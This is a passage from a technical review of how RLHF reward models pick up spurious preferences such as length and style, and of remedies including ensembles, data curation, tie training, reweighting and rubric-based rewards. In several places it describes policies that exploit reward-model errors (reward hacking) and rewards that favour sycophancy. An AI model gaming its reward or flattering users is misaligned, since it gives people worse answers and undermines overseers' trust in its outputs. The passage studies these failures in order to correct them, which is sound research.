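| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The paper's main reported gain, over 5% on complex tasks, holds on the hard split, but the penalty lowered accuracy on the easy split. Accuracy also fell slightly when both answers had the same style. The penalty made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at recognising correct answers.

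That can still be useful. A policy trained against the λ = 0.001 model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained against the standard model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers and the score adjusts for length, was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. (The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is a relative figure.)

Verhoeven and colleagues also included a centring penalty on the scores, and their models memorised plenty of pairs anyway.

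### When retrained models disagree

Overfitting should make reward models disagree, because each training run fits slightly different accidental patterns in the data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about two points, which is enough to turn an even prediction into a confident one. Some of this variance could come from a harmless constant added to all of one model's scores, but the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied considerably across models.

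However, the ten models weren't really independent. They shared one frozen language model and differed only in the final layer, which had 2,048 weights in each model. Fitting only that layer is ordinary logistic regression, so all ten should approach essentially the same predictions if they train for long enough. They trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which moves a weight by about 0.02 at most. The random starting weights of such a layer are usually about that size, so much of the disagreement may come from those starting weights. Models trained entirely separately might disagree more or less.

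The usual response to such disagreement is to average several reward models into an *ensemble*. Write the score of model k as

$$r_k(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_k(x,y),$$

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all the models share and ε_k is an error peculiar to model k. If the individual errors are independent, averaging ten models shrinks them by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The shared error stays the same size however many models one adds. If all ten learned from raters who liked long answers, their average likes long answers too. Using the lowest of the ten scores doesn't help either when every model overrates the same response.

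Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that a policy that improved under one reward model often didn't improve under another trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced the problem, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when only the later fine-tuning differed. Even then, some forms of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar mistakes.

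Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, that as an ensemble grows, a policy optimised against it approaches the performance of one optimised against the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but that hacking persists if the members share errors. They also show that the damage from a reward error grows exponentially with the error's size and with the inverse of the KL penalty's strength.

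A more elaborate approach also misses errors that the reward models share. Banerjee and colleagues make the policy more cautious about responses on which the reward models disagree. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 without it for each combination of models. The cautious policies' results varied much less, but their average reward was no better. The paper's theory assumes that each score is the true reward plus noise centred on zero, which rules out shared bias. When all ten models overrate a response, their scores have low variance, so the method treats them as reliable.

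Public reward models probably share many errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

The preference for elaborate style is a shared error of this kind. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model five times on the first Skywork dataset (about 80,000 pairs). Accuracy averaged 87.6% on RM-Bench's easy split and 42.4% on its hard split. The standard deviations across the five runs were only 0.3 and 1.2 points. Averaging the five models would leave the 45-point difference almost unchanged.

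### Scale and curation

Liu and colleagues made the largest public attempt to solve the problem with better data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million of them, and trained eight reward models on these with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

The selection had two stages. In the first, people checked pairs under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human judgements as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. This produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which needed no people, kept pairs on which the best reward model so far was confident enough and used further automated checks on the rest.

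| Reward model | Training pairs | Parameters | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, Llama | 80,000 | 8 billion | 64.7% |
| First series, Gemma | 80,000 | 27 billion | 67.6% |
| Second series, Qwen | 26 million | 0.6 billion | 74.4% |
| Second series, Qwen | 26 million | 1.7 billion | 78.7% |
| Second series, Qwen | 26 million | 4 billion | 81.6% |
| Second series, Qwen | 26 million | 8 billion | 82.6% |

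The smallest new model beats the old model 45 times its size, so the data mattered more than the parameter count. The exact gain is less certain, because Hong and colleagues tested the same public version of the old Llama model and got 70.1% rather than 64.7%. Their result would cut the improvement at eight billion parameters from 18 points to 12.5.

These results don't show that more data of the same kind would have helped, because the second series also has new sources, rechecked labels and mostly newer base models. Checking with a search engine corrects labels that would otherwise have favoured a fluent but false response, which removes some of the raters' bias as well as noise. Based on their own tests, Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the curation as well as the quantity of data.

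The automated stage shares a weakness with ensembles. A reward model that favours confident answers will assign high certainty to pairs in which the confident answer won, so the filter will keep them. This may help explain why the second-series models in Fein and colleagues' tests still undervalued hedged correct answers and often favoured answers that agreed with users' mistakes, even though curation seems to have overcorrected for length.

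Changing the loss has helped less than changing the data. Liu and colleagues compared the first-series Gemma model with several published variants that used modified losses or architectures, and none beat it on average across the benchmarks. They caution that the comparison covers only one family of models.

### How much would unlimited data cure?

More preference pairs from the same source would probably do very little to reduce the common style biases. With 80,000 pairs, the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins has a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points, so a lead of several points is a property of the source, not sampling noise. Wang and colleagues likewise report that surface cues predict the chosen response in their training distribution. They raised accuracy on the hard split by 14.2 points just by reweighting the existing pairs, so a shortage of data wasn't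 the obstacle.

Overtraining Verhoeven and colleagues' models for two extra passes lowered their accuracy by two or three points, which is small compared with the 28% to 35% of held-out pairs that even the best models got wrong. Many of those errors reflect inconsistent raters or real differences in taste, and would remain even with unlimited data.

Better models could reduce length bias without new data, because a model that can identify correct answers can rely less on length. The second Skywork series is consistent with this, since accuracy on RM-Bench rose with model size among models trained on the same 26 million pairs.

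Overfitting in the strict sense probably matters more for rare features. Hundreds of thousands of pairs are enough to estimate the average effect of length precisely, but a particular phrase may occur in only a dozen of them. If the reward model gives that phrase a large weight by chance, its accuracy hardly changes on a test set where the phrase is just as rare, but a policy optimised against the model can use the phrase in every answer. More data would help, and so would an ensemble of reward models trained on different pairs, since they would be unlikely to overweight the same phrase by chance.

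## Can training data be built so that irrelevant features stop predicting the label?

Developers can try to stop a reward model from favouring long answers by adding or reweighting training pairs until length no longer helps predict the label once quality is known. This works well in experiments where the researchers decide what counts as quality. On public benchmarks the gains are smaller, and some come with lower accuracy elsewhere.

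Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The winning answer recommends ten minutes and adds a paragraph on cooling and peeling. The losing answer is "Four minutes." The winner is more accurate and longer, so this pair supports a reward for length just as well as a reward for accuracy. The methods differ in which extra pairs they use to separate length from accuracy.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

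*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal diagram. In the diagram, the prompt and the two answers determine a quality signal, while the answers alone determine an *artefact*, such as length or bold text. The quality signal influences the label, and the artefact may too.

One method is meant to remove the influence of irrelevant features, such as length and formatting, by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. For each prompt, it combines the prompt's own two answers with four from two other randomly chosen prompts. A prompt about boiling an egg might be combined with prompts about renewing a passport and tuning a violin. The six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight of the other 14, an answer about the egg is paired with an off-topic answer and labelled the winner, so "Four minutes." beats a long, neatly formatted passport guide. In the remaining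 six, both answers are off-topic and the pair is labelled a tie.

Because both egg answers are each paired with all four borrowed answers, the winners in these eight pairs aren't longer than the losers on average across the whole dataset. If a developer used all 15 pairs, the average length difference between winners and losers would shrink to a fifteenth of the original.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs, scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The original and kept pairs totaled 2.4 million, so the model must have been off by that much on about a third of the new pairs it scored. In the original data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. After the additions, winning answers were slightly shorter than losing ones on average.

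| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat, hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why the reasoning score didn't improve, but not why it fell four points. Perhaps millions of comparisons with off-topic answers taught the model to favour relevance, which doesn't help when both solutions address the problem and one contains a mistake.

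They also trained policies with DPO on labels from each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so the new policy's responses were mainly shorter and about as appealing as before. With best-of-64 selection, the unadjusted rate improved more, from 57.6% to 63.0%.

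Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the extra pairs removes any influence of the artefact on the label. That doesn't follow, because the original pairs are still in the data, and if raters like long answers, those labels still depend on length. A model could satisfy every new label by checking which answers are about eggs, then choosing the longer one when both are. The trained model evidently didn't do this, at least not fully, since it chose much shorter answers, but the causal diagram doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise this way.

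### Changing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that makes finer comparisons. A language model first lists the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. In the egg example, it might change the long answer to recommend four minutes, and this version would be ranked below the original. It might also correct the short answer to "Ten minutes.", which would be ranked above "Four minutes." The answers in each pair differ in accuracy but have nearly the same length.

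Some improvements do change the length. A clearer answer may need an extra sentence, and a label that rewards the clarity then rewards the extra words too. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Two egg answers are equally useless to someone tuning a violin, however long they are. (A model could get around these ties by checking relevance first, as with the borrowed answers.)

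This method requires a list of the causal features but not the spurious ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4% according to the abstract, or 4.5% according to the introduction, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The reasoning gain is consistent with the idea that a reward model needs training to distinguish right answers from nearly identical wrong ones, which off-topic answers can't provide.

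Bharadwaj and colleagues start from a list of spurious features, such as length, vagueness and jargon. They measured how often reward models preferred versions of an answer that exaggerated one of these features, then fine-tuned the models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled worse. For example, a padded copy of an answer would lose to the unpadded original. After fine-tuning, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between models and people in how often they chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little or no loss of overall accuracy on RewardBench.

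This recipe can overshoot, because it trains the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. In the earlier worked example, ordinary training gave accuracy a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.27. Suppose we add pairs with equal accuracy and a one-unit difference in length, in which the shorter answer always wins. By the same linear formula, the weight on length falls to zero when these pairs make up 9% of the data. At 20% it is −0.30, so the model penalises length more strongly than it originally rewarded it. This may be how some newer reward models came to undervalue long, correct solutions in mathematics. The recipe is also wrong for features that people like for good reasons. People chose the more structured version of an answer as often as the reward models did, so training the models to penalise structure would move them away from human judgement.

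Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) apply counterfactual augmentation to length alone in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They use pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. For the egg question, the first kind could pair a one-line version of the ten-minute advice with a long version, and the second could pair a long ten-minute answer with a long four-minute one. The second kind matters because a model that has only learned to ignore length still needs another basis for choosing between answers.

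### Labelling equal answers by coin toss

Moya and colleagues propose tie training. A developer takes two equally good answers that differ in spurious features, such as short and long versions of the ten-minute advice, picks the "winner" at random and adds the pair to the ordinary data. Across many such pairs, the longer version wins half the time. The method needs no special tie label and no change to the loss.

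It may seem odd that random labels teach anything, especially since random errors spread over all pairs shrink every weight by the same factor. The difference is that these labels apply only to pairs with nothing at stake. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the loss averaged over both possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big] \;\approx\; \log 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

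The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. A tie therefore penalizes the score gap. Since the two answers differ only in length, the model can avoid the penalty only by reducing its weight on length. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature in spurious directions, meaning that the loss now rises more steeply as the weight on length moves away from zero. The ties do not penalize the weight on accuracy.

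In matrix form, the coin toss gives ties an average feature difference of zero, and their second-moment matrix Σ_tie is zero except among the spurious features. If a share α of the pairs is ordinary and the rest are ties, the optimum under the linear approximation solves

$$\big[\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big]\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

If a quarter of the data in the worked example are ties whose length differences have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.08. The weight on accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.76, close to the 0.80 it would have if length weren't available, because the weight on length now captures less of the effect of accuracy.

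Moya and colleagues prove a general bound for the case where the spurious features vary equally and independently, with variance λ₀ in ordinary pairs and σ² in ties:

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\theta_{s}\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio of 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375, so at least 62.5% of the spurious weight disappears (69% in the worked example). More ties shrink the weight further but, in the two-feature case, cannot reverse its sign, so they are safer than pairs in which the shorter answer always wins. If good labelling has already produced a weight of zero, ties leave it there.

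If a reward model can't judge accuracy well, training it to ignore length will make it worse at predicting the labels of ordinary pairs.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a small language model (one billion parameters) that had to recommend one of two hotels. A formula based mainly on price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including building age, lobby size and street number, had no effect on quality but followed it almost perfectly in the training data. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without added ties, which made up 30% of the mixture. (The main text gives α = 0.3, which by its own definition would mean 70% ties, but the appendix makes clear that ties were the 30%.)

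They then tested each model on new hotels with the usual correlation, with the correlation suppressed, and with it reversed, so that the better hotel had the older building and the smaller lobby.

| Training data | Usual correlation | Suppressed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weak ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With strong ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

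In a strong tie, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite extreme values for all seven irrelevant details. In a weak tie, the details followed quality as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels. In a separate sweep, accuracy under reversal rose by 11.4 points when strong ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%.

With strong ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, although any remaining bias toward big lobbies should have hurt accuracy more under reversal. The test without the correlation may have been harder. The appendix splits the 74.0% in the first row into 74.5% for pairs where the first hotel was better and 77.8% for the others, which can't average to 74.0%.

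The larger limitation is that the experiment is synthetic. The researchers wrote the quality formula, so they could compute which hotels tied, and they knew every irrelevant detail because they had added it. No such formula exists for a chatbot's answers. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on natural preference data, and that nobody has a systematic way to build ties at scale.

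They show that ties needn't be exact. If the answers in a tie differ slightly in quality, the penalty also applies a little to the causal weights. In their simulation, the variance of the quality differences was a fiftieth of the variance of the spurious differences, and the benefits remained. But the simulation made the two kinds of difference independent. They probably aren't independent in real text, since a longer version of an answer usually contains something extra.

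### Choosing which ties to use

Training on millions of extra pairs takes a lot of compute, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose which ties to train on. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both answers equally, so they first train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to rank the candidate ties.

The more thorough of the two rankings estimates each tie's *influence*, meaning how much the model's overall reliance on spurious features would fall if training included that tie. This requires the gradient of every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The simpler ranking uses only the size of the score gap, |m|. If the differences within ties are normally distributed in a suitable way, a tie's expected influence is provably proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about twelve times the expected influence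 of one with a gap of 0.5, and ranking by gap size is the best option on average without further information.

On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, training with 500 large-gap ties brought accuracy to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. The researchers also inserted emojis into pairs from a safety dataset, so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. On that test, accuracy was 68.4% with large-gap ties and 59.3% with random ones. The ranking that took less work matched the more thorough one on the hotel task and beat it on the emoji task.

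Ranking ties by score gap seems riskier outside such experiments. The researchers made each tie by changing only irrelevant details, so a large gap had to come from bias. In natural data, a large gap may instead mean that one answer is better and the tie label is wrong. The method would pick out these mislabeled pairs and train the model to ignore a real difference in quality. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes a reliable pool of ties and leaves open how to build one.

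### Reweighting the pairs already there

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweight the existing pairs without adding new ones. They aim to close the gap between RM-Bench's easy split, where style favours the right answer, and its hard split, where style favours the wrong one.

They first train a reward model as usual and then sample many slightly different versions of its weights. If the versions that fit a certain training pair better also tend to do better on the hard split, giving this pair more weight should help with the hard split. Their measure of this is the pair's *susceptibility*,

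$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big],$$

where φ is the loss on a benchmark split, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair lowers the benchmark loss. The researchers specify the change they want, which includes doing deliberately *worse* on the easy split, solve for the smallest reweighting that should produce it, and retrain. Where a pair's weight comes out negative, they swap its winner and loser.

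| RM-Bench split | Original weights | Target with 3 losses | Target with 15 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |

The simpler target, which uses one loss per split, cut the accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits from 45 to 17 points without improving overall accuracy. The model relied less on style but became no better at recognising correct answers, as with the score penalty that Hong and colleagues tried. On code, accuracy on the hard split stayed at 29%.

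It also did serious damage on harmless requests that the model ought to answer, where accuracy on the easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs reward length, so the method had cut their average weight to about a quarter, but they also teach the model not to refuse needlessly. Restoring their weights recovered about two thirds of the loss without reducing accuracy on the hard split. This repair was possible because the weights can be read, which is an advantage over opaque methods.

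The more detailed target uses a separate loss for each split in each of five domains and mostly avoids this problem. But it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The method also swapped the labels of 18% of the training pairs, which is a lot to reverse based on one benchmark. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, so the gains on the hard split partly show that the method can improve the results it optimizes for.

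Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on current hardware. The resulting weights also raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 points for a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a model from another family.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Patterning needs a benchmark that exposes the bias, and most of the other methods need someone to name it. *RewardExplainer* instead uses a language model to compare two answers and propose which behaviour raised the better answer's score, such as restating the user's details. A second model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Training the explainer to prefer explanations that pass raised the pass rate to 48% for one reward model, compared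 with 36% for GPT-4o without such training.

To remove the biases found this way, they keep the winning answer to a prompt and rewrite the losing one to include the suspect behaviour. In the egg example, "Four minutes." might become "You should boil it for exactly four minutes." The long ten-minute answer is still labelled the winner, so the reward model learns that a decisive tone alone doesn't make an answer better.

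| Reward model | Before | After equal amount of general data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8 billion parameters | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2, 1.7 billion | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

These are average accuracies on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks. Training on more ordinary preference data alone (middle column) produced more than half of each improvement. The targeted pairs added a further 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On a second bias test, the extra gains were larger for the two older models (5.3 and 4.4 points) and again tiny for Skywork, whose developers had already curated its training data heavily.

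Even these gains could come from the reward model learning to recognise GPT-4o's edits, since GPT-4o rewrote every losing answer in the targeted data and left every winning answer alone. The PRISM results showed that reward models pick up on who wrote a text. The method may therefore replace one spurious feature with another, and training on general data doesn't control for this. A fairer comparison would also have GPT-4o make a neutral edit to the winning answers. Coin-toss ties don't have this problem, because the edited answer wins as often as it loses. Crome's rewrites also appear on both sides, since improved answers win and degraded ones lose.

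One of the six biases on the list was "credibility through quantified uncertainty", meaning the use of precise error ranges to seem well calibrated. A language model classified this behaviour as having little to do with quality. Error ranges can certainly be used as a trick, but several current reward models already rank hedged correct answers below confident wrong ones, and training on pairs in which the answer with stated uncertainty always loses could make this worse.

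### Who decides that two answers are equal?

All of these methods need a judgement about quality from outside the original labels, and errors in that judgement carry over into the reward. Ties show this most clearly. In the worked example, one extra unit of length raises the biased reward as much as 0.4 units of accuracy. A judge with the same bias will call two answers tied when one is a unit longer and 0.4 units less accurate. The reward model already gives these two answers the same score, so training on any number of such ties leaves the bias unchanged.

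In practice, language models make most of these judgements, and they have biases of their own. For example, the general models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favored flattering answers much more than people did, so they would be a poor choice for finding ties that differ only in flattery. Direct rewriting avoids some of this bias, because a developer who removes the bold formatting from an answer knows without a judge that the words are the same. It works less well for length or tone, because changing them tends to change the content too.

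Training on ties can increase a model's reliance on features that nobody thought to vary. A tie penalises only weight on the features that differ between its two responses, and the weight it removes can move to other features. Suppose raters favour both length and headings, winners lead by 0.3 on each, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring accuracy, ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.40. If a quarter of the data then consists of ties that vary only in length, again with five times the usual variance, the weight on length falls to 0.12 while the weight on headings rises to 0.54. Someone who measured only length bias would see the improvement but miss the increased reliance on headings.

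Moya and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know what to vary could pair answers from unrelated prompts, which differ in many ways at once. The off-topic ties in *RRM* are pairs of this kind. Leaving them out of the training data lowered the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised its MT-Bench score.

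## Can the reward be limited to factors that could plausibly matter?

A developer can list the criteria that might make an answer better, score each answer on every criterion, and use preference data only to set the weight of each criterion. This removes biases that none of the criteria can express. The reward can still favor a biased feature if a criterion correlates with it, and language models trained against such lists have learned to score higher while writing worse answers.

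Crome also starts from a list of quality attributes, but it uses them to create training pairs for an ordinary reward model, which can still respond to anything in the text. Here the reward depends only on the listed criteria.

### Fixing the criteria and fitting the weights

Let φ(x, y) be the scores of a response, one for each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r_\beta(x,y) = \beta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

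and training chooses only the weights β.

In the earlier worked example, ordinary training gave accuracy a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.27. If accuracy is the only criterion, the same formula gives it a weight of 2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and length has no weight. The raters' preference for length is still in the labels, and it inflates the weight on accuracy. This is harmless here because any positive weight on a single criterion ranks answers the same way.

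Now add a second criterion, the amount of detail. Suppose raters don't care about detail as such, but detailed answers tend to be long (a correlation of 0.8), and detail has no other connection with accuracy. Accuracy and detail then have a correlation of 0.4, and winners lead by 0.24 on detail. The equations become

$$\theta_a + 0.4\,\theta_d = 0.80, \qquad 0.4\,\theta_a + \theta_d = 0.48,$$

which give accuracy a weight of 0.72 and detail a weight of 0.19. If one extra unit of length brings 0.8 units of detail, it now earns 0.15 points, more than half of the original 0.27. With a correlation of 0.4 between length and detail, it would earn only 0.03. Detail is a sensible criterion, so someone checking the list for irrelevant features would have no reason to remove it.

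### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built an early reward model of this kind in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They asked a language model to score each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as factuality, relevance, readability and whether it was too long. They added the reply's length as a 14th factor because it improved results on one dataset, although length arguably shouldn't count. They then set the 14 weights using logistic regression on the score differences.

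With so few weights, the model can memorise little. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one of each pair to pick the best of up to 256 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the two compositional models continued to agree about the picks, while the two ordinary reward models increasingly disagreed.

The overoptimisation test used another reward model, trained on more data from more varied sources, as a stand-in for true human preferences. This model labelled the training data, each method learned a reward from those labels, and the learned reward then picked the best of n responses. The table shows the rank correlation between the learned and "true" scores as n grew. A value near 1 means the "true" score kept rising with the learned one. The win rates come from Claude 2, which compared the best of 16 responses with a random one.

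| Reward | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Criteria scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Criteria scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

SHP is a dataset of replies to Reddit posts. The Flan-T5 row is the fairest comparison because the ordinary reward model used the same model and data. The test of the GPT-3.5 version was easier because the cost of grading limited it to 16 candidates.

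On HH-RLHF, most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model came from asking a language model for its judgement. When Go and colleagues asked Flan-T5 for a single helpfulness score, it won 70.7% of comparisons. Splitting the judgement into 14 criteria added about 3.5 points, roughly the size of the standard error. On SHP, the difference between the Flan-T5 version and the ordinary model is well within the error.

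Some of the fitted weights also had the wrong sign. In the Flan-T5 version, relevance had a weight of −0.056 and readability −0.120, so if two replies had otherwise equal scores, the more relevant one got a lower reward. The scores were mostly positively correlated with each other, which makes individual weights unstable, and the regression did not require the weight on relevance to be positive.

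### Biased labels in university admissions

More recent work borrows this restriction from research on *label bias*, which occurs when recorded judgements differ systematically from what they are supposed to measure. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores.

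The usual approach converts each document into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content. Gender was almost perfectly predictable from these embeddings. Given a man and a woman, a simple regression ranked them correctly 99.6% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Isley and colleagues show why this matters. Let T(x, m) and T(x, f) be male and female versions of the same application. The average gap between a model's predictions for the two versions is

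$$\text{gap} = \text{gap with unbiased labels} + 2b\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(T(X,m)) - \pi(T(X,f))\big],$$

where π is the probability, given the embedding, that the applicant is a man. They estimated the expectation at 0.91, so the model reproduces nearly all of the bias in the labels. At b = 2.5 the formula predicts a gap of about 3.9 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. Hardly any women remained in the model's top 20%.

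Even after names, pronouns and other gendered words were deleted before making the embeddings, a regression could still tell which of two applicants was the man and which the woman 81.3% of the time. The researchers instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 criteria that ought to matter, and had language models score every application on them. They call these scores *rubric embeddings*. Gender was predictable from them only 61.7% of the time. Models trained on them showed almost no gap between male and female versions of applications, and their top 20% had the most even gender balance and the highest true scores of any method in the main comparison.

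The embedding models predicted the biased scores better than the rubric models did, but predicted the true scores worse. Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on new labels from the same source as the training labels, which here would have led them to pick the wrong one.

This success depends on the criteria covering nearly everything that determines the true score. That was plausible here because the people who gave the scores helped write the criteria. People who compare chatbot answers have no shared list of criteria and may have trouble saying what they look for.

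Comparing male and female versions of an application also can't detect a bias that acts through the criteria themselves. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and the labels undervalue women, the fitted weight on public service will be too low. They also simulated labels that gave a bonus to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom are men. The rubric models still showed no gap between the two versions, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew. The rubric recorded degree subjects, so the bias came back through them, just as length came back through detail in the worked example.

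### A reward built from a constitution

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A higher score on any item means more of one behaviour. Harsh and soft feedback are separate items because a single scale would place good feedback in the middle, where no linear weight could reward it.

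Many items hardly ever came up in the experiments. The researchers kept only the items whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time, plus any they needed for their interventions. This left 89 active items.

They then fitted the weights separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a set of candidate responses on the 89 items. It also read the whole constitution and ranked the same responses by repeatedly choosing the best of those remaining. The weights maximise the likelihood of these rankings under the Plackett–Luce model,

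$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j\ge k} e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two candidates. About 800 rankings set the weights for each model. All of these preferences came from AI, so the experiment tests the method without showing how it copes with human raters.

Each policy was fine-tuned to imitate the highest-scoring response to each prompt, chosen from a fixed pool. Changing the weights on selected items moved the trained models' political lean and willingness to help with risky requests in the intended directions, and each adjustment had fairly little effect on the other behaviour.

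The first version of the sycophancy item checked for features such as praise, but praise can be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the model, and scores how far the judgement in the original response shifted towards what the user wanted. A companion item covers shifts in the opposite direction.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward encouraged sycophancy even though the constitution Gemma had just been given discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty proportional to both items' scores. They then asked the trained models to rate the same piece of work on a five-point scale after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the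 two ratings for all three models. It also worked on written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the difference remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because a grading error can make a sycophantic response look like the least sycophantic one.

Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy could reflect something other than a preference for it, since the regression included 88 other scores. The same was probably true of the negative weight on relevance that Go and colleagues found. In either case the reward was wrong, and a developer could find the error by reading the weights, whereas finding the same fault in an ordinary reward model takes a purpose-built test.

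The researchers also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours could only have weights of zero or above, and undesirable ones zero or below. They did not constrain the two items for left-leaning and right-leaning political argument. The data can then determine how much sycophancy lowers the reward, but can't make sycophancy raise it. This version gave similar results in all the experiments.

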